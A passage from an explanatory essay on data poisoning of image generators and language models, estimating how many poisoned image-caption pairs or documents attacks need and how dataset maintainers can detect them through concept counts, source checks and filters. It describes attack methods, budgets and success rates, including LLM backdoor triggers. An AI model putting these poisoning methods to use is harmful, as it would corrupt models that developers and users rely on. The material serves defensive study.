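The relation also applies only to optimised pairs. With mislabelled pairs, an attack on the model trained from scratch needed 44 percent as many poisoned pairs as related clean pairs to reach 92 percent success, about 22 times the share needed with optimised pairs. Interpreting a poison budget therefore requires knowing the type of poisoned pair and the success rate it refers to.

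### Why the earlier total misleads in update training

Shan and colleagues also attacked three models already trained on hundreds of millions of pairs: Stable Diffusion 2, SD-XL and DeepFloyd. The models' training data included an average of about 986,000 pairs related to each targeted concept, 436 times as many as the from-scratch model's. The success rate was 85 percent with 750 mislabelled pairs and more than 90 percent with 1,000. At the from-scratch model's ratio of mislabelled to clean pairs, the attack would have needed between 220,000 and 440,000 mislabelled pairs.

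The explanation is that the 986,000 earlier pairs had shaped the model's weights but were no longer in the training data. During an update, every bad pair pushes the weights towards the wrong picture, and only clean pairs in the same update push them back. Their number follows from the concept's share:

share of related pairs = 986,000 / 600,000,000 = 0.164%

related clean pairs in the update = 100,000 × 0.164% = 164

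This assumes that the update is a random sample with the same mix of concepts as the original data. The 750 poisoned pairs then outnumber the related clean pairs by more than four to one.

The size of the update is uncertain. The paper's table of models gives 100,000 pairs, but its appendix gives 50,000, which would contain only 82 related clean pairs. Ding and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, say the earlier study used 50,000, which suggests the appendix is correct for at least some of the experiments.

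| | Related clean pairs in training | 750 bad pairs relative to them | 1,000 bad pairs relative to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier training | 986,000 | 0.08% | 0.1% |
| Update of 100,000 pairs | 164 | 460% | 610% |
| Update of 50,000 pairs | 82 | 910% | 1,220% |

Counting only the clean pairs in the update explains why the attack is feasible, but not why it takes so many poisoned pairs. In training from scratch, the attack succeeded with 1,000 mislabelled pairs, 44 percent of the number of related clean pairs, while attacks on updates took several times the number of related clean pairs. Perhaps a model that already draws dogs well needs more poisoned pairs to unlearn how. An update may also be too short, or change the weights too little at each step, for fewer poisoned pairs to have much effect. The experiments don't separate these explanations, but attacking models with different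 amounts of earlier training, using exactly the same update, would.

Adding clean pairs later doesn't quickly undo the damage either. Shan and colleagues continued training a poisoned model on 200,000 more clean pairs, and the attack still succeeded 84 percent of the time. If the poisoned concept were as common as the average concept, about 330 of those pairs would relate to it. A developer therefore can't count on the next routine update to repair the model.

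The size of the next update matters as much as the size of the original dataset when estimating how many poisoned pairs an attack needs. The table applies four semantic frequencies from LAION-Aesthetics to both sizes.

| Concept | Semantic frequency | Related pairs in 600 million | Related pairs in a 100,000-pair update |
|---|---|---|---|
| portrait | 3.28% | 19.7 million | 3,280 |
| neon | 0.93% | 5.6 million | 930 |
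| dragon | 0.104% | 624,000 | 104 |
| alien | 0.012% | 72,000 | 12 |

Even a concept like "dragon" has only about a hundred related clean pairs in a small update. If a developer chooses the new pairs for a purpose, such as improving portraits, the share of every other concept could fall further. Counting a concept's pairs in the update is therefore better than estimating their number from its share of an older dataset.

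### Extrapolating to a full training run

The update experiments don't show how many poisoned pairs it would take to corrupt a concept if they were present throughout a large model's training. If the 2 percent relation held, a concept with 986,000 related clean pairs would need about 20,000 optimised poisoned pairs, or 0.003 percent of 600 million. The same calculation gives 1,440 for "alien" and 394,000 for "portrait".

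No one has tested this, and training a large generator repeatedly with different numbers of poisoned pairs would be very expensive. The extrapolation also goes far beyond the from-scratch experiments, which used a smaller model and a dataset of about a million pairs. A larger model might learn a false association from fewer examples. The number of poisoned pairs needed might also barely rise with the amount of clean data, as in recent experiments on language models, in which case 20,000 could be far too high.

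### The near-constant number in language models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase chosen by the attacker. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and tried to plant a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016 percent for the largest.

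They found much the same in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, success passed 80 percent at between 50 and 90 bad samples whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. A formula that they fitted to one set of GPT-3.5 results shows how weak the dependence on dataset size is:

success = (2 / n)^(0.9^b)

Here n is the number of samples in the dataset and b is the number of bad ones. For 80 percent success, the formula gives 32 bad samples with n = 1,000 and 37 with n = 100,000. Both are below the 50 to 90 in the actual runs, so the formula is better at showing the small effect of dataset size than at predicting the number of bad samples.

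This result need not contradict the linear relation in image generators, because the two studies varied different kinds of clean data. Souly and colleagues used triggers that ordinary text is very unlikely to contain, such as a phrase of three invented Latin-sounding words. Even a large clean dataset would therefore contain almost nothing that could teach the model a competing response to the trigger. The image attacks, by contrast, targeted words such as "dog", for which the clean data contains many correct examples.

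In the fine-tuning experiment on harmful requests, the data included closely related clean samples, which were harmful questions without the trigger, followed by refusals. But Souly and colleagues always used equal numbers of these and poisoned samples. Increasing the dataset a hundredfold added only harmless questions and answers. The result is compatible with the competition argument, which also predicts that unrelated data should make little difference.

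When Shan and colleagues added related clean pairs to an image generator's training data, the number of poisoned pairs needed rose. A direct test in language models would put the trigger into more and more clean documents, each followed by normal text, and check whether 250 poisoned documents still worked. Until someone runs that test, "near-constant" is a finding about rare triggers and shouldn't be applied to common concepts in image generators.

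Two of Souly and colleagues' other experiments are relevant to update training. In the first, they took a 6.9-billion-parameter model after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text and trained it on bad samples, using the same step size each time. Four batches of bad samples were enough at all three points, so the amount of earlier clean training made no clear difference. This resembles the result for the 986,000 earlier pairs in the image models, although the earlier text presumably didn't contain the trigger.

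The second experiment shows that unrelated clean data can affect poisoning. When all the bad samples came at the start of fine-tuning, later training on harmless questions eventually reduced the backdoor's success to almost zero. Twenty bad samples had some effect at the start of fine-tuning but none at the end, after the model had trained on the harmless data, while 100 also worked at the end. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for these results. A simple count of related clean samples can't explain them either, because the harmless questions had nothing to do with the trigger.

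Training settings also affect how many poisoned samples are needed. Cutting GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate (how much each training step changes the weights) to a sixteenth raised the number of bad samples needed from 20 to 90. A four- or fivefold difference between image experiments could therefore come from training settings rather than from the number of clean pairs.

CLIP models give similar results when the target is a single picture. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) reports that 1,000 poisoned images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025 percent, changed the model's label for a chosen picture 60 percent of the time. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) kept the share of poisoned pairs fixed while the dataset grew. The attack's success rate rose quickly once there were enough poisoned pairs and then levelled off, so success didn't depend only on the share. A single picture, like a rare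 trigger, has few clean pairs that compete directly with the attack, so these results don't show what happens when the target is a common concept.

### Tests on newer image generators

The closest test on newer generators comes from largely the same University of Chicago group. In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) poisoned 25 concepts at once in updates of 12,500 pairs, with 125 poisoned pairs per concept. Newer designs are evidently no more resistant, since plain mislabelled pairs succeeded 85 percent of the time on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 93 percent on SD-XL and 100 percent on FLUX, a 2024 generator with a different network design.

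For the Stable Diffusion 2 series, 125 mislabelled pairs achieved about the same success as 750 in the earlier study. This would be expected with a smaller update if mislabelled pairs compete with clean pairs about the same concept. About 9,375 of the update's 12,500 pairs were clean, and at the earlier average share of 0.164 percent, about 15 of those would concern each target. The mislabelled pairs would then outnumber the related clean pairs by about eight to one, which is similar to the earlier study's ratio of five or nine to one, depending on the size of its updates.

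This comparison depends on a guess about how many clean pairs relate to each target. Wu and colleagues chose their targets from the 100 most common concepts in each dataset, which could well have shares above 0.164 percent. If a target's share were 1 percent, it would have about 94 related clean pairs, and the poisoned pairs would barely outnumber them. Counting the related clean pairs in the actual updates would replace the guess with the true number and take little work.

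The success rates are also not quite comparable. Wu and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever their classifier didn't recognise the picture as the target, which happens 9 percent of the time even with an unpoisoned Stable Diffusion 2.1. More importantly, 3,125 of the 12,500 pairs in their update, or 25 percent, were poisoned. Ding and colleagues found that poisoning many concepts together also damages concepts that weren't attacked. When they poisoned 100 concepts, with mislabelled pairs making up 8 percent of the update, accuracy on the other concepts fell from 90 to 66 percent. Some of the success that Wu and colleagues measured may be general damage of this kind, so 125 pairs might do less against one concept in an otherwise clean update.

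Wu and colleagues also trained one model from scratch on about 500,000 pairs, with 500 poisoned pairs for each of 25 concepts, and reached 97 percent success. If those concepts were as common as the 121 in the earlier study, each had about 1,100 related clean pairs, and the number of poisoned pairs was about 44 percent of that. Shan and colleagues found 92 percent success at the same ratio. The agreement is encouraging, but Wu and colleagues' result comes from a single model, and their poisoned pairs were of a different and probably somewhat stronger kind.

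Independent evidence is more indirect. In *Silent Branding Attack*, a KAIST study, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried to make SD-XL add a logo to its pictures. When they put the logo only on backpacks, poisoning 5 percent of the training images made it appear in 48.5 percent of pictures in their test for the word "backpack". When they didn't tie the logo to any word, it appeared in only 10.5 percent of pictures with 25 percent of the training images poisoned, and in 45 percent with all of them poisoned.

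Less interference from clean images could explain the difference, consistent with the competition argument. However, tying the logo to the phrase "4K, high quality", which isn't a concept with its own clean pictures, worked almost as well, at 45.5 percent. The result shows that a model learns a narrow association more easily than a general habit. The study varied only the share of poisoned images, so it didn't measure how the number of clean backpack pictures affects the attack.

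Studies often report only the share of data that is poisoned, which makes such comparisons difficult. *TooBad* (2026), a study of triggered backdoors in diffusion models, reports 68.4 percent success when 0.2 percent of the data is poisoned and 93 percent at 1 percent. A share of 0.2 percent is 100 images in a dataset of 50,000 and 1.2 million in a dataset of 600 million. Without the number of poisoned pairs and the number of related clean ones, a result like this can't confirm or contradict the competition argument.

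Machine-written captions change both the number of clean pairs and the number of poisoned pairs needed. Wu and colleagues surveyed 13 generators and found that every one since DALL·E 3 with a documented captioning method used a vision-language model to write captions. Such a model would normally replace the false caption of a plain mislabelled pair with a correct one, so the figures of 500 to 1,000 apply mainly to developers who keep the alt-text. Wu and colleagues therefore studied images meant to make captioning models write false captions. The models did so for 71 to 93 percent of the images, depending on the dataset and the model, so getting 125 bad pairs into training would take roughly 135 to 175 images. Long machine-written captions should also increase the number of related clean pairs for most concepts. If the competition argument holds, an attacker would then need more poisoned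 pairs, but none of these experiments compares the same clean pictures with short and long captions.

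## Watching concept counts for signs of poisoning

An attacker who wants a generator to draw cats when users ask for dogs has to get captions about dogs into the training data. This should raise the count for "dog", so a developer might notice the attack by comparing each concept's count in every new batch of image-caption pairs with its count in an earlier batch of the same size. The developer can then investigate unusual rises, though it is hard to decide which rises are unusual.

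Shan and colleagues tested this idea and found it difficult to apply. They compared concept counts in two random samples of 500,000 pairs from LAION-5B and repeated this ten times. On average, the counts of over 19.2 percent of concepts differed by more than 30 percent between the two samples. They also found that when an attacker adds 300 poisoned pairs for one concept to the data for their from-scratch model, the count changes by less than 30 percent for over 91 percent of the targeted concepts. A rule that flags every rise above 30 percent would miss most of these attacks. On a list of 22,833 words, it would also raise roughly 2,000 false alarms, assuming that half of the chance differences are rises.

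These results are a good reason not to use one percentage for every concept, but a weaker reason not to count. Adding 300 pairs raises a concept's count by less than 30 percent only if it already has more than 1,000, so most of the targeted concepts must have been fairly common. The large differences that arise by chance come from rare concepts.

### Why rare concepts fluctuate more

If a concept's expected count in a random sample is N, its standard error is about √N, as with the caption samples described earlier, so its variance is about N. The variances of two independent samples add up, so the difference between their counts has a variance of 2N:

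standard deviation of the difference = √(2N)

as a share of the count = √(2N) / N = √(2/N)

| Expected count in each sample | Standard deviation of the difference | As a share of the count | Chance of a difference over 30% | Rise of three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 32% | 34% | 19 pairs |
| 50 | 10 | 20% | 13% | 30 pairs |
| 200 | 20 | 10% | 0.3% | 60 pairs |
| 2,260 | 67 | 3% | Almost none | 202 pairs |
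| 20,000 | 200 | 1% | Almost none | 600 pairs |

In a sample of 500,000 pairs, a concept with a share of 0.04 percent has an expected count of 200. Over 92 percent of the concepts in LAION-Aesthetics have a word frequency below 0.04 percent. If LAION-5B is similar, most concepts in the test had counts low enough for chance to produce large percentage differences. For a concept with an expected count of 38, the counts would differ by more than 30 percent between two samples about 19 percent of the time.

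### Setting the threshold by the count

Measuring each rise in standard deviations works better than using a flat 30 percent threshold. Concepts in the from-scratch experiment had an average of 2,260 related clean pairs. Adding 300 pairs to a concept of that size raises its count by only 13 percent, which the flat threshold would miss. But the standard deviation is 67 pairs, so the rise is about 4.5 standard deviations, which chance would almost never produce for a single concept.

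A developer who checks thousands of concepts at once will get false alarms. Chance alone produces a rise of more than three standard deviations about 0.135 percent of the time, which for 22,833 concepts means about 31 false alarms per batch. A threshold of four standard deviations reduces this to less than one but misses more attacks. Because the clean counts also fluctuate, the 300 added pairs would cross the lower threshold about 93 percent of the time and the higher one only about 68 percent of the time.

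Comparing the new batch with the average of several earlier ones reduces the noise. With ten earlier batches, the standard deviation falls from 67 to 50 pairs, so 300 added pairs become a rise of 6 standard deviations. For concepts with fewer than about 20 pairs, the normal approximation behind these thresholds is poor, and an exact test is safer. If a concept has 2 pairs in the old batch and 10 in the new one, the exact test calculates the probability of getting at least 10 heads in 12 coin tosses, which is about 2 percent. On a list of thousands of concepts, a fivefold rise from such a small count is therefore unremarkable.

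Word frequency can be a more sensitive sign of poisoning than semantic frequency, even though semantic frequency better predicts which concepts are easy to poison. By the earlier estimate, only about 320 of the 2,260 pairs name the concept. If all 300 poisoned captions use the name, the number of captions naming it nearly doubles, a rise of about 12 standard deviations. But poisoned captions can use related words instead of the name, so it is worth watching both frequencies.

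Even a well-chosen threshold can't catch every attack. Fifty optimised pairs were enough for a 70 to 80 percent success rate, but adding them to a concept with an expected count of 2,260 raises the count by less than one standard deviation.

### Counts also change without an attack

These calculations assume that both batches are random samples from the same unchanging source. Shan and colleagues point out that this is often untrue, because news, trends and the country of collection affect which concepts appear.

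In *TiC-CLIP*, Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) show how image-caption data changes over time. They dated 12.7 billion pairs from 2014 to 2022 by the month Common Crawl first recorded them. COVID-19 appears as a new concept in the later data, and pictures of masks shift from masquerade masks to surgical ones. In a separate set of Flickr captions, the mix of nouns moved further from that of the first period over time. Text datasets also change, and *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that drift over the years within one text corpus can be as large as the difference between two corpora.

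Words also cluster by topic, which makes their counts vary more than they would under random sampling. *Assessing Language Models with Scaling Properties* (2018) describes Taylor's law, in which the standard deviation of a word's count grows as a power of its mean. Random sampling gives an exponent of 0.5, but the paper measured 0.62 in a collection of Wikipedia text. If captions followed the same pattern, and counts near 1 varied only as much as in random sampling, the standard deviation for an expected count of 2,260 would be about 170 pairs instead of 67. The 300 added pairs would then be a rise of less than two standard deviations instead of more than four. Captions may well behave differently from Wikipedia articles, however.

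Larger batches may not solve this problem. In *Scaling laws and fluctuations in the statistics of word frequencies*, Gerlach and Altmann (2014) found that the standard deviation of the number of different words in texts of a given length grew in proportion to the average. Longer texts therefore did not show the smaller relative variation that simple sampling predicts. They attribute this to differences in topic. Doubling the number of pairs in a batch reduces sampling noise, but a football tournament will raise the share of football captions just as much.

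Duplicated pages add further noise, so it is better to count distinct images. If every caption about a concept appears ten times, the standard deviation for an expected count of 2,260 rises to about 213 pairs.

Some harmless-looking clusters affect models. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found 798 similar pictures in Conceptual Captions with the same caption about a birthday cake with number-shaped candles. They suspected that models had learned the picture as an accidental trigger, and recovered a pattern from a CLIP model they had trained on the dataset. Adding this pattern to other photos changed the model's answer to the intended one 92 percent of the time. A sudden rise in a concept's count can therefore deserve attention even if nobody caused it on purpose.

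The developer's own processing can change counts too. Garg and colleagues found preliminary evidence that filtering with existing CLIP models favours older data. A new filter or captioning model could shift thousands of counts at once, so the developer should run the old batch through the new process before comparing it with the new batch.

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, suggests that gradual changes more likely indicate drift and abrupt ones tampering. This is a reasonable starting point for operators of AI systems, but it is less reliable for web captions, because news can make a concept common within days and a patient attacker can add pairs slowly. A more direct approach is to set each concept's threshold by how much its share varied across past batches. Garg and colleagues' dated pairs could provide this history for concepts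 that existed before 2023.

### What a dataset maintainer can do

#### Rank concepts by exposure

Before looking for attacks, a maintainer can work out which concepts would be easiest to corrupt by counting the related clean pairs for each concept and ranking them from fewest to most. Each training stage needs its own ranking, because a concept with a million pairs in the original training data may have only a hundred in the next update. The maintainer should first check concepts that have few clean pairs but appear often in prompts.

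The table shows how much 100 added pairs would stand out for each of the four concepts in the earlier example of a 100,000-pair update, if random sampling were the only source of noise.

| Concept | Related clean pairs | Standard deviation of the difference | 100 added pairs, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| alien | 12 | 5 | 20 |
| dragon | 104 | 14 | 7 |
| neon | 930 | 43 | 2.3 |
| portrait | 3,280 | 81 | 1.2 |

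The most exposed concepts are also the easiest to monitor, because their counts fluctuate by only a few pairs, even though the percentage changes are large. The attacks on updates described earlier typically used 100 pairs or more, so counting looks more useful for small updates than it did in the from-scratch test. A popular new film could also add 100 captions about dragons, but a person can check that many pairs in an hour.

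#### Inspect sudden rises

The dataset's table gives the web address of every picture, so a maintainer can check where the new pairs came from. Pairs added because of a news event usually come from many websites, so 300 new pairs from two or three sites are more suspicious. *AI Data Security* goes further and suggests trusting a pair only if it appears on many websites. That rule could remove much of the data for rare concepts, because many of their pictures probably appear on only one site.

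New pictures that don't show the concept named in their captions can also be a sign of poisoning. Suppose 1,000 captions mention dogs and 800 of the pictures show one. Adding 300 pictures of cats with captions about dogs lowers the share from 80 to 62 percent, while a real surge of interest in dogs should leave it about the same. This check doesn't work well for optimised pairs, because their pictures still look like dogs to people and to many recognition models.

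If the cause remains unclear, the maintainer can leave the concept's new pairs out of an update without knowing which ones are bad. This does little harm when the model already draws the concept well, but it is a poor choice for new concepts or ones whose appearance has changed.

#### Combine counts with other signals

Concept counts can greatly reduce the number of clean pairs that other filters wrongly flag. Shan and colleagues tested a filter that scores how well each caption matches its image. It found 89 percent of plain mislabelled pairs but only 47 percent of optimised ones, and it wrongly flagged 10 percent of clean pairs. In a dataset of 1 million pairs with 300 plain mislabelled ones, the filter would flag 267 of the bad pairs along with about 100,000 clean ones. If an unusual count points to a concept with 2,260 clean pairs, the filter can check only that concept's pairs. Assuming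 the same error rates, it would flag the same 267 bad pairs and only about 226 clean ones.

If the pairs were optimised, the filter would find about 141 of the 300, and the rest could still be enough to corrupt the concept. Another filter, which removed pairs with unusually high training loss, lowered the attack's success by less than 5 percent. Replacing all captions with machine-written ones lowered it by less than 6 percent.

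Huang and colleagues used a different signal, the distance between an image's CLIP vector and its nearest neighbours in a random batch. Poisoned images are rare, so their neighbours are mostly clean images that look different. With a trained CLIP model, the method checks about a million pairs in 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs. In most tests with one type of image network, it ranked poisoned images as more suspicious than clean ones 97 to almost 100 percent of the time, but it was less reliable with another type. The tests used attacks on CLIP with a trigger or a single target picture, so the method may work less well against prompt-specific poisoning of generators. Pictures of rare concepts may also have few close neighbours, so a maintainer should recount rare concepts after removing outliers.

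*What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) looks for mismatches between the concepts in a caption and those in its image. In a case study with 500 dog-related pairs, this method detected plain mislabelling very well. Like the caption-matching filter, the method could help sort the pairs behind an unusual count.

Some attacks leave the counts unchanged. If someone buys an expired web domain and replaces its pictures, the captions in the dataset's table stay the same. *AI Data Security* recommends storing a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from the file) for each picture and discarding any download that doesn't match its hash.

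*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent test of count monitoring, though on language models. A word-frequency filter caught every sample with a fixed trigger word but flagged only 4 to 5 percent of covertly poisoned samples, close to its 3.6 percent false-alarm rate on clean data. Prompt-specific poisoning is easier to detect by counting when its captions have to name the target, but a normal count is still weak evidence that a batch is clean. After an update, the maintainer can also generate pictures of the most exposed concepts and check that they still look right.
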